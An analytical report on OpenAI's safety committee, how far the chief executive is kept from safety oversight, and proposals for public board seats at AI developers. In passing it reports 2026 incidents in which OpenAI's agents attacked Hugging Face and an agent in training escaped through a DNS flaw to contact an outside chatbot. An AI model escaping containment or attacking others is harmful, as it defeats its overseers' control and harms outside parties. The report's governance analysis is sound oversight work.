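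The committee's chair must be a Foundation director and cannot be a director of the Group. No such rule covers the other members, and three of the committee's five probable members (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) sit on both boards, which would give the Group's directors a majority on the committee that oversees it.

Neither set of terms bars the chief executive from the committee. Altman could not chair it while he was a Group director, but the Foundation's board could apparently reappoint him as an ordinary member without breaking any published term.

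The terms on halting a release are much stronger. Bonta confirmed that the committee can require safeguards or stop a launch, and also required a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. If this works as written, managers need the committee's agreement before they act, so the committee does not have to notice a problem and object in time.

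OpenAI had to give Bonta the contract but has not published it. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the public does not know which actions count as safety and security. Both attorneys general explicitly mentioned halting releases and gave the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops models, but neither mentioned halting a training run or an internal test. Whether the committee can halt those probably depends on the contract's wording. This matters because the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release.

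Kolter also has the right to observe every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and to receive all the information that Group directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. This lets him learn about a planned launch while the business is still discussing it, instead of a few days before the safety review. But if managers keep a test result from the whole board, his observer role gives him no right to see it. The OpenAI Foundation has not published the terms of Paul Christiano's observer seat.

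Two less noticed terms affect how well the committee can work. If the Foundation and the Group disagree about what staff and services the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The directors could therefore give the committee the dedicated staff it appears to lack without asking Altman. The other term gives Bonta's office regular meetings with OpenAI's senior managers and the Foundation board's Mission and Strategy Committee, but not with the SSC.

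### Can the full board overrule the committee?

The published documents do not make clear how the committee and the full board share authority over launches. In 2024 OpenAI gave the committee oversight of launches "along with the full board", which could mean that either body can delay a release or that they decide together. The 2025 terms confirm the committee's authority but do not mention an appeal to the board.

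Under Delaware law, a board that creates a committee can normally change its members or withdraw its powers by majority vote. OpenAI's agreement with California makes it harder to withdraw the powers of OpenAI's safety committee. The Foundation promised that the committee would keep its authority to halt releases, and the agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute. OpenAI must also notify Bonta before any material change to the committee's authority, and Jennings before significant changes in governance.

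Replacing the members would be easier. A majority of the Foundation's directors could presumably replace the four members other than Kolter, and even Kolter, provided the new chair was not on the Group's board. The directors would still owe a legal duty to the mission, and Jennings would probably expect notice, but neither agreement lets an attorney general veto their choice of members.

Even if Altman is kept off the committee, he could cast the deciding vote on who its members are. The Foundation has eleven directors, of whom five probably sit on the committee. If those five wanted to hold back a model and the other six, including Altman, wanted to release it, the six would have a majority of the board. Without Altman's vote, the board would be tied five to five. A conflict-of-interest rule might require him to abstain, but OpenAI has not published the details of its policy.

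Such a fight may never happen. Publicly replacing a safety committee because it had stopped a release would cause a scandal and invite an investigation, so the other directors would probably look for a compromise, and committee members who know they can be replaced may do the same.

### Five degrees of exclusion

Excluding the chief executive from safety oversight can mean at least five things. A company can bar the chief executive from chairing the body that oversees safety, sitting on it, voting on its decisions, helping choose its members, or controlling what they are told. Most public discussion of this issue at OpenAI has been about whether the chief executive sits on the body, which is easy to check from a list of members.

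| What the chief executive is denied | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's board |
|---|---|---|
| The chair | Yes, while he is a Group director | Yes, but his sister has it |
| A seat | Yes in practice; no published rule requires it | No |
| A vote | Yes on the committee; no on the two boards | No; he also broke ties under the charter in force before the share sale |
| A part in choosing members | No public sign of it | Yes for the four Trust seats; no for the other three |
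| Control over what members are told | Only partly | No public rule ensures it |

OpenAI has gone furthest on the three most visible points but has done less about how members are chosen. The attorneys general required a nominating committee made up only of independent directors, but the requirement applies to OpenAI Group, whose directors do not choose the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SSC's members come from the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that board's directors, including Altman, choose who fills its seats. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no public confirmation that even the Group's nominating committee existed.

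Control of information may matter most. OpenAI's directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and their stated complaint was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Keeping the chief executive out of meetings does not help directors if he has already withheld information they need.

The SSC has some sources of information besides Altman. It meets people from the safety and security teams, and Kolter can observe the Group's meetings. Korbak and colleagues, the dismissed safety researchers, wrote that one of them had talked to board members and senior executives about his work on keeping models' reasoning readable, which suggests that some contact took place outside formal briefings. But OpenAI's managers decide who works on the safety teams, and those employees can lose their jobs.

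Managers also make the decisions that the committee reviews. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them. The SSC then oversees those decisions without Altman, who is not excluded from making them. This division of work is sensible if the committee hears about the recommendations that the leaders rejected, but fairly weak if it sees only the final plan.

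Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, helps to oversee safety as a board member, but he does not choose most of the other directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust does, and he is not a trustee. OpenAI's chief executive, by contrast, is not on the safety committee but helps to choose the directors from whom the committee draws its members.

Anthropic's arrangement would probably be better if the Trust's directors were numerous and well informed, because they could outvote or dismiss Amodei. But while one of the Trust's board seats is empty, the board can split evenly, and if Amodei still has his tie-breaking vote, he would decide the outcome. The Trust also does not review individual releases. Until the seat is filled, OpenAI's committee looks like the better protection against a rushed launch.

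A committee would also lose more by excluding Amodei. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of research problems in the field, with Christiano and four others, and he may understand the technical evidence better than any of Anthropic's outside directors. The committee could still invite him to explain a test result, then ask him to leave before it voted. Boards routinely do this when deciding executives' pay, so that executives don't set their own.

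### What would a chief executive tell a strict committee?

A more serious objection to excluding the chief executive comes from Adams and Ferreira's case for friendlier boards. In their model, directors both advise the chief executive and monitor him. He benefits from their advice when they understand the business, but he may dislike being monitored. The same information helps directors do both jobs.

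In the model, the chief executive knows something about a project that the board does not, and chooses whether to share it. Sharing it gets him better advice, but it also helps the directors judge his plan, and they may then make the decision themselves. More independent directors monitor him more closely, so he risks more by telling them. If the board is independent enough, he withholds the information, and the board then gives worse advice and has less information to monitor him with.

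An example with invented numbers shows how this might work at an AI company. Suppose a chief executive has a worrying test result. Good advice about it would gain him 2 points, and being overruled would lose him 10. Showing the result to a friendly committee raises his chance of being overruled by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 1 point. The advice is worth more than that, so he shows it. If the committee is strict, the chance rises by 40 percentage points and the expected loss is 4 points, so he hides the result.

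Suppose the strict committee must approve the release and refuses to do so without the test result. If the delay would set the chief executive back 5 points, he loses 5 by hiding the result and 2 by showing it, after counting the value of the advice, so he shows it. An approval right can therefore solve much of the problem that independence creates, as long as the committee knows enough to ask for the right test.

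Kolter testified that the SSC's requests for more data had delayed models many times, which fits this fairly well. Managers who want to launch on time have a strong reason to answer such requests, but no similar reason to volunteer bad news about a training run or internal test that the committee does not have to approve. On this reasoning, the committee would know more about releases than about what happens inside the company before them.

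The model also assumes that the board depends on the chief executive for information, which a company can change. For example, since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a company listed in the United States has itself hired, paid and overseen the outside auditor. Employees must be able to send the committee complaints anonymously, and the company must pay for any advisers the committee needs. The chief executive can attend part of a meeting and argue with the auditor, but cannot fire the auditor for talking to the committee. An unhelpful chief executive would be much less of a problem for a safety committee with the same rights over outside evaluators.

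### Does it matter who picks the directors?

There is better evidence about keeping chief executives out of director selection than out of safety oversight. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack (1999) studied more than 300 Fortune 500 companies in the mid-1990s. They counted a chief executive as involved if he sat on the nominating committee or the company had none. Companies where the chief executive was involved appointed fewer independent outsiders and more people with conflicts of interest, such as business dealings with the company. When these companies did appoint an independent director, their share price reacted less favourably than at companies where the chief executive was not involved.

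The share price result is more interesting because investors seem to have valued those directors less when the chief executive had helped to pick them, even though the directors were formally independent. But investors may have been reacting to something else about these companies, since a powerful chief executive can influence many things besides appointments.

In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq tightened their rules on independent boards and on who could nominate directors. In *Board Structure and Monitoring* (2015), Lixiong Guo and Ronald Masulis compared companies that had to change with those that already complied. At companies that had to adopt a fully independent nominating committee, a chief executive's job came to depend more on performance, relative to companies that already had one. The effect appeared even where most of the board was already independent, and it was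 larger where the chief executive had sat on the nominating committee.

Both studies measured what shareholders care about. A board that is quicker to dismiss a chief executive for poor returns is not necessarily quicker to dismiss one for taking risks with the public, and might even push him to take more of those risks. But directors probably also act differently on safety depending on whether the chief executive helped choose them. If so, Altman's vote on the Foundation's board deserves more attention than his absence from the committee.

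### The committee and the events of 2026

The rogue-agent incidents were the committee's first public test, and very little is known about what the committee did. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said only that the committee would oversee the company's investigation afterwards.

Some decisions before the attack look like ones a safety committee would want to make, particularly the decision to resume testing after the agents had crashed a server. But it is not clear that the committee could have made that decision, because its undisputed power is over model releases and no model was being released.

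The next decisions came in August. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had determined on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI described the new monitoring in detail, including an estimate that it used computing power equal to about 20 percent of the workload being monitored, but did not mention the SSC.

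OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the critical rating, and the company launched the model on 3 September. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an article that a technology outlet posted on a Chinese news portal, reported that the committee had the final say on releases, including Astra's, and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. It is a weak source, but its claim about releases agrees with the attorneys general's terms. If the approval right works as Bonta described it, the committee must have approved Astra or at least decided not to stop it. Christiano was not a member at the time of that decision, because he joined six days after the launch.

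Outsiders would like to know why the committee let Astra go ahead. OpenAI itself described the model as harder to monitor than its predecessors, and released it less than two months after disclosing that the company's agents had attacked another firm. The committee may have had good reasons, and it may have set conditions or delayed the launch by weeks.

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote to Altman on 9 September, the day Christiano's appointment became public. He asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and what role it had played in the investigation and the work with outside auditors (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked whether OpenAI had rejected, or failed to carry out, any of the committee's recommendations, and requested answers by 24 September.

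The question about auditors was a good one. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, had investigated the agents' behaviour. Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of the investigation and given them data on only one week of the operation. If the committee was overseeing the investigation, it either agreed to that limit or did not know about it. An audit committee in the same position would have hired the investigators itself.

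His question about recommendations was less precise. He described the committee as making recommendations to the board, which was accurate in May 2024 but has been incomplete since that September. OpenAI could truthfully answer that it had never rejected a recommendation and still not reveal which releases the committee had approved, delayed or never considered.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI's agents escaped again on 20 September, despite the security upgrades the company had made after the Hugging Face attack. An agent in training had used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It is not publicly known whether the committee asked for this pause, approved it or heard about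 it later.

A committee of part-time directors could not have met before that incident was over. Monitoring software detected the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. These figures come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the safety procedures the company published on 18 November. The committee could, however, have decided months earlier who was allowed to stop a job, how quickly they had to act, and who had to agree before training resumed.

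OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says models now have to pass a safety review before they move from research to staff use, and another before public release. Once someone gives the order, a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. The Safety Advisory Group may check the review decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the document, the committee's oversight therefore extends to the research stage, where the 2026 incidents began. This is encouraging, but that oversight could range from approving decisions in advance to reading about them at the next meeting.

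Under the same procedures, any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident to the public, but the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders, decides if there is disagreement. The SSC would be a more natural judge because its members have less reason to worry about embarrassing the company.

### What the committee's silence is worth

Kolter cited confidentiality when he declined to tell O'Brien in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release. There are fair reasons for confidentiality. Members may speak more freely if their doubts will not appear in the press, and safety reviews contain details that would help attackers. If Kolter answered only when the committee had never halted a release, people would soon realize that a refusal meant it had.

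This refusal is weak evidence of how active the committee was, because Kolter would presumably have given the same reply if it had stopped five models or none. Six months later he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. The public does not know whether either request came before the interview, but anyone who took his silence in 2025 as proof of inactivity might well have been wrong.

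OpenAI's silence in 2026 is somewhat stronger evidence. The company published long accounts of what had gone wrong and how it had responded, while a senator and California's attorney general were asking questions. If its independent committee had ordered the August pause, OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to mention it. Suppose someone initially saw a 50 percent chance that the committee had given such an order, and a 40 percent chance that OpenAI would have disclosed it. OpenAI's failure to mention an order should lower their estimate to about 38 percent, which is a real change but far from showing that the committee did nothing.

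We can't learn much from Kolter's two requests either. They came in the roughly 20 months between the committee's reform and his testimony, when OpenAI released many models. Perhaps nearly all of those models were ready when they reached the committee. The lack of pushback he described could mean that managers respected the committee or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept. To know which, we would need to know how long the delays lasted and what the company changed.

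Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose when and how its safety committee had required safeguards or delayed a model, and what the committee had learned about each incident. OpenAI could publish this without revealing technical secrets. The Federal Reserve's interest rate committee does something comparable, even though leaks of its discussions can move markets. It publishes minutes three weeks after a meeting and full transcripts about five years later. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) found that when members learned that the public would see their transcripts, the less experienced ones prepared more thoroughly but became less willing to engage in debate. The researchers thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

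Most of what the public knows so far about the committee's decisions comes from testimony Kolter had to give under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. More may emerge through other legal demands. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

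Christiano wrote when he joined that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify that Altman is not on the SSC, but they can verify hardly anything about how the committee uses its power. Even a published count of delays would need careful reading, because a committee that asked difficult questions early enough might never have to delay anything.

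## Should the public or the government hold seats?

Insiders, or people whom insiders picked, choose nearly all the directors at OpenAI and Anthropic. One remedy is to let the public, or a government acting for it, fill some seats. None of the letters to the attorneys general included this idea, and the shareholder proposals went no further than an advisory council. Written proposals for public voting seats at AI developers are rare, and the two clearest came from American politicians in June 2026.

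A public-interest director represents the public rather than the shareholders, and can get the seat in at least four ways. A president or a public agency can appoint the director. An independent body can appoint one, as the Long-Term Benefit Trust does at Anthropic. Employees or users can elect one. The company can also pick somebody itself and call that person a public representative.

These directors depend on different people to keep their seats. A government appointee may have to leave after the next election, while a director the company picked can lose the seat by annoying the board. Employees know the company well but often own its shares. Users have no such stake, but few of them may vote. When Facebook asked its roughly one billion users to vote on changes to its policies in 2012, about 670,000 did.

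### Two proposals from 2026

Bernie Sanders, an independent U.S. senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would require companies with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI to pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half of each company. Sanders's office valued these shares at about $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

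A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and name as many directors at each company as those shares could elect. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by leaders of Congress, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners could not own shares in an AI company, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job at one for five years after leaving the commission.

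The bill covers the directors in much less detail than the commissioners. It calls for "qualified individuals" without defining the qualifications, and its rules on shares and past jobs apply only to commissioners. It also requires an annual report on what commissioners do on company boards, although another clause bars commissioners from sitting on those boards. This is presumably a drafting mistake, but as written, the report could leave out the directors, who hold the seats.

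The bill is also loose about safety expertise. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says a commissioner would have "AI safety expertise", but the bill itself requires experience in developing, deploying or governing AI systems. A former head of hospital sales at an AI company could arguably qualify two years after leaving.

Sanders told the Senate that the government would have "an equal representation on each company's board" and could block decisions that hurt the public, according to the record on GovInfo, a federal archive. The bill gives the government half of every class of stock but does not guarantee it any number of seats. A founder with 60 percent of the votes would drop to 30 percent.

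On a literal reading, Anthropic would have to issue a second Class T share and give it to the government. The Trust and the commission would then have equal votes on four of the seven board seats, so neither could fill one without the other's agreement. At OpenAI, the government would share the Foundation's right to appoint the Group's directors only if that right belonged to a class of stock.

The bill would free the commission's directors from the usual duty to the company. They would instead have to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". Nobody could sue them for doing so. But the bill does not rank the five goals, so a director could vote to release a risky model because a delay would lead to job losses.

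Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who was running for the Senate in Michigan, proposed in Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026) to require that "50%+1" of the board seats at companies developing the most advanced AI be "publicly appointed or democratically elected". The plan is hard to judge because it does not explain who would appoint these directors or who could vote for them. Anthropic would need at least four such directors on its board of seven. Directors chosen by the Trust would presumably not count, because the public has no part in choosing the trustees.

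El-Sayed's plan cites two precedents for public board seats, along with the veto that American utility commissions have over major utility decisions. Neither board precedent fits very well. One is Norway's board seats at Equinor, an energy company about two-thirds owned by the state. But Norway keeps its civil servants off the boards of such companies and acts mainly by voting its shares. Equinor's employees, however, elect three of its directors.

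The other precedent for board seats is the Federal Reserve, whose twelve regional banks have nine directors each. Six must represent the public, but private banks elect three of those six. The Fed's governors appoint the other three, and even these appointees can have conflicts of interest. Stephen Friedman, an appointee who chaired the New York Fed's board, was also a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs when it came under the Fed's supervision in September 2008. He bought more Goldman shares that December, while the New York Fed was seeking a waiver to let him stay. He resigned in May 2009, after the press reported the purchase.

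Neither proposal is close to becoming law, although the November elections helped both. In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. El-Sayed has since won his race, as Guillen's *El-Sayed becomes first Muslim U.S. senator* (2026) reported, and the Democrats have taken the Senate, according to Mesa's *Abdul El-Sayed beats Mike Rogers, becoming first Muslim senator, Fox News projects* (2026). The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

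Trump may not object to public ownership in principle. He said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

### Shares without a seat

OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company and hopes other developers will do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Altman had raised the idea with Trump and spoken to Sanders, according to CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point. None of the coverage mentions a board seat, and by early December no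 government stake in either company was publicly known.

A government board seat would be unusual for this administration. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counts thirty deals since January 2025 in which the federal government took an ownership stake, worth $26.7 billion in all. The best known, for about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, gave the government no board seat and no right to information, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). The deal also requires the government to vote with Intel's board, as Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake* notes.

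A passive government stake in OpenAI, with nobody on the board to represent the public, could be worse for safety than no stake. The White House was already deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and Axios pointed out that a stake would give the White House a financial interest in those decisions. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, an episode of their economics podcast, Patterson and Mallaby worried that a government might help a company it partly owned even against the national interest. Mallaby mentioned a report that after the government bought shares in Intel, the commerce secretary had pressed other technology companies to consider Intel as a supplier.

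Google DeepMind's founders once sought outside oversight without involving a government. They spent years negotiating with Google for more independence, and one suggestion was a legal structure like a nonprofit's, so that no single company would control powerful AI. Google rejected the request in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Verge Today recounts. Parmy Olson, the reporter who broke the story, later described plans for a board with independent members in her book *Supremacy* (2024). A revival of these plans looks unlikely. Demis Hassabis, the founder who ran DeepMind, stepped aside in August 2026, and his successor reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

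### What government directors have done elsewhere

The United States has put government directors on private boards several times since the 1860s, usually at companies it had given money or special rights.

| Company | Public seats | Who filled them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific, from 1864 | 5 of 20 | The president | Insiders overcharged the railway; the House censured one government director |
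| Comsat, from 1964 | 3 of 15 | The president, with the Senate's consent | No clear effect on the company |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 5 of 18 at each | The president | Accounting scandals; seats empty from 2004; government takeover in 2008 |
| General Motors, from 1971 | 1 | The company | The director publicly opposed management over South Africa |
| U.S. Steel, from 2025 | 1 agreed, 2 appointed | The president | The government threatened a veto to keep a plant working, and the company gave way |

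Congress gave the Union Pacific railway land and loans to build west from the Missouri River. An 1864 law let the president name five directors, who could not own shares in the railway. Every committee had to include at least one of them, and they had to report on the work's progress to the secretary of the interior. Few later laws have given government directors so much access.

The government directors on Union Pacific's board did not prevent one of the largest corporate scandals of the nineteenth century. People who controlled the railway also owned Crédit Mobilier, the company that built it, and paid themselves inflated prices for the work. They sold Crédit Mobilier shares cheaply to members of Congress. One of the government directors, James Brooks, was also a congressman and arranged for his son-in-law to hold some of the shares. The House censured Brooks in 1873.

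Congress created Comsat in 1962 as a private company to run communications satellites. The first three directors appointed by the president were the president of the University of California, the head of the AFL-CIO and Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors. They were capable people, but a businessman like Donner could have reached the board without a president's help. The law gave the three no special duties, staff or powers. In a 1965 Harvard Law Review article, law professor Herman Schwartz doubted that such directors could do much to protect the public.

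Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks. The president named five of the eighteen directors at each company for one-year terms, so many had barely learned the business before they left. Some got the seat as a political reward. The Chicago Tribune found that Rahm Emanuel, a former aide to President Clinton who joined Freddie Mac's board in 2000, earned at least $320,000 for about fourteen months and sat on none of the board's committees. Both companies had serious accounting scandals while presidential directors were on their boards.

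President Bush stopped filling the government seats on the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2004, and Congress abolished them in July 2008. The government took control of both companies that September and eventually put about $190 billion into them. The collapse is weak evidence against government directors because their seats had been empty for four years, and the earlier accounting scandals are better evidence.

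As a condition of U.S. Steel's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in June 2025, the government got the right to name a director, and Trump later appointed two Commerce Department officials to the board. The government also got a golden share, which lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants or moving jobs abroad. When the company planned to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant that September, the administration threatened to use the veto, and the company dropped the plan. A lone director could have argued and voted against the plan but could not have blocked it.

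Lincicome (2026) objects in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* that the golden share gives the state control over a wide range of business decisions. That is a fair criticism, but people who want an AI release stopped might favor a golden share because it gives the state that control.

### The public director whom General Motors chose

In 1970 a group of young lawyers who held twelve General Motors shares began Campaign GM. They asked shareholders to add three board seats for public representatives, and proposed a biologist, a clergyman active in civil rights and a former White House adviser on consumer affairs to fill them. The proposal won 2.44 percent of the vote that May.

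A few months later, GM set up a public policy committee of five outside directors. In January 1971 GM appointed its first Black director, Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia who ran job training programmes. GM chose him itself, which is supposed to be the weakest way to fill a public seat. At the annual meeting that May, he supported a shareholder proposal for GM to leave South Africa because of apartheid. The rest of the board opposed it, and shareholders rejected it by a wide margin.

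Sullivan stayed on GM's board for twenty years. In 1977 he published a code of conduct for American companies in South Africa, and GM was among the first to sign it. GM announced its withdrawal in 1986, when sanctions and a weak economy were driving many American companies out, so it is hard to tell how much he influenced the decision. He was already well known and did not depend on GM for his career, which probably made it easier for him to disagree in public, but a company could just as easily have chosen someone who kept quiet.

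### Employees on the board

Germany has the most experience with employee-elected directors. Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Employees generally elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 workers and half at those with more than 2,000. At the larger companies, the chair breaks ties, and shareholders can choose the chair if the two sides disagree on who it should be.

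The effect of these directors is hard to measure because companies that have them are larger and older than companies that don't. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, avoids this problem by comparing similar German stock corporations founded shortly before and shortly after a reform in August 1994. Until then, even small stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 workers, but existing ones had to keep following the rule. To check that nothing else had changed at the same time, the paper also looks at companies of another legal type, which the reform did not affect.

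The study found no effect on wages, or on how the companies divided their income between workers and owners. If anything, companies with employee directors invested more, although many economists had expected them to invest less because owners might put in less money if workers could claim more of the return. This is good evidence that a minority of employee seats does not ruin a business. It is also reason to doubt that a third of the seats would change much, since employee directors presumably want higher pay and wages did not rise.

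The study did not measure safety, and Volkswagen is a discouraging example of employee and government seats. Employees elect half of its twenty-member supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder, names two more members. In 2015, when the state's premier, Stephan Weil, sat on the board, Volkswagen admitted that it had put software that cheated emissions tests in about 11 million diesel cars. Two years later it emerged that Weil's office had sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech to the state parliament about the scandal, which the office described as a fact check.

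Employees of an AI developer may know about a dangerous test result months before an outside director does, but they might not elect someone who would act on it. When OpenAI's staff backed Altman in November 2023, many of them had shares whose value depended on the company's success, and an employee director would very likely have voted with him. Reserving the seat for someone elected by the safety teams would partly solve this problem, but managers would still influence who could vote, because they decide who works on those teams.

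### Would a public director be heard?

The legitimacy argument for public seats is that decisions about advanced AI affect people who have no say in them. El-Sayed's plan quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making these decisions. An elected government has a better claim to speak for the public than trustees who choose one another. But a government seat only partly solves this, because an American appointee would represent a small share of the people an AI accident could hurt.

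The other main argument is access to information. A public director would see the board's papers, could question managers before a release, and might notice a problem that no regulator had thought to ask about. But governments can get information without a seat. California's attorney general meets regularly with OpenAI's managers under the terms of the company's restructuring. An inspector with the power to demand documents would also, unlike a director, owe the company no loyalty.

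That loyalty can seriously conflict with a director's duty to keep company secrets. A government director who learned that a model had tried to escape its testing environment would want to tell the official who appointed her. The Union Pacific law solved this by making directors report to the government. The Sanders bill protects its directors from lawsuits for pursuing public goals but does not say whether they can pass confidential information to the commission. Managers who expect them to pass it on may put less in the board's papers, which would leave the other outside directors less informed too.

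Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed a more ambitious kind of public director in *Where the Law Ends* (1975). A federal body would nominate several "general public directors" for each large company, and the company's board would approve them. They would spend about half their working time on the company and have their own staff. They would mainly check that the company obeyed the law, that employees could bring them complaints, and that bad news reached the company's leaders.

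Stone also wanted "special public directors", experts whom a court or agency could place at a company that kept breaking the law, or at one in an industry with a hazard that ordinary regulation handled badly. AI development fits the second case well. A special director with staff and one task, such as checking how the company contains its models during training, would have a much clearer job than Comsat's three presidential directors had.

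Critics thought that even well-supported public directors would end up isolated. Phillip Blumberg, another law professor, had warned in 1973 that directors who represented outside groups would bring those groups' disputes into the boardroom. Managers and the other directors could then settle important questions before the meeting. Like Stone, Ralph Nader, Mark Green and Joel Seligman wanted stricter boards, but in *Taming the Giant Corporation* (1976) they preferred full-time directors elected by shareholders, each responsible for a subject such as consumer protection.

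Giving the public more seats would solve the isolation problem but create others. With half the seats, as Sanders promised, public directors could block any decision, but the other directors could also block a decision to delay a release. With El-Sayed's majority, public directors could not be outvoted, but whoever appointed them would in effect run the company.

That person would probably be a politician. Sanders's bill tries to protect the commissioners by letting the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law on the Federal Trade Commission has the same wording, but Trump still dismissed two FTC commissioners in March 2025. *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from the American Action Forum, which favours free markets, adds that the other directors might change their votes for fear of government retaliation. If so, a government with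 only a few seats could influence many more votes than its own.

The American Action Forum also objects to one owner having directors at every competing AI company. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate how rivals compete, but the group doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when all the directors have the same goals. For people worried about safety, the ban may be the bigger problem. Developers often argue that they cannot slow down alone, and a shareholder with half the votes at every company could make them slow down together. Sanders said the public must be able to "slow it down", but a joint pause in training would look very much like the coordination that the bill forbids.

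The government is also a customer of AI companies. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Some people fear that a government director would push for such uses. The Sanders bill puts its commission in the Treasury, which partly separates the government as shareholder from the military as customer, but the same president appoints the people in charge of both.

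## How were OpenAI's appointments since 2023 received?

OpenAI reserves no board seats for the public. Eleven outsiders have joined its board since November 2023, and only two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, had done AI safety research. From October 2025 onwards, the last column below shows the number of OpenAI Foundation directors.

| Date | Joined | Left | Directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
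| March 2023 | – | Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis | 7 |
| Mid-2023 | – | Will Hurd | 6 |
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor, Larry Summers | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley | 3 |
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Sam Altman | – | 7 |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | – | 8 |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter | – | 9 |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi | – | 10 |
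| By October 2025 | – | Fidji Simo | 9 |
| November 2025 | – | Larry Summers | 8 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince | – | 10 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | – | 11 |

### The empty seats of 2023

Nine people sat on the board at the start of 2023. Hoffman left in March, as did Zilis, an executive at one of Elon Musk's companies. Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left a few months later to run for president. Six directors remained: Altman; Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board; Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. By November these six had filled none of the three empty seats.

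A few days after Altman's dismissal, The New York Times reported that the directors had vetted four candidates for one seat but could not agree on any. According to its sources, the stalemate hardened a divide that set Altman and Brockman against the other directors. The newspaper did not name the candidates or report whether any of them had worked on AI safety. Toner and McCauley both cared a great deal about safety, so the subject very likely came up. But Altman may also have objected to particular people for ordinary reasons, or wanted directors who had run large companies.

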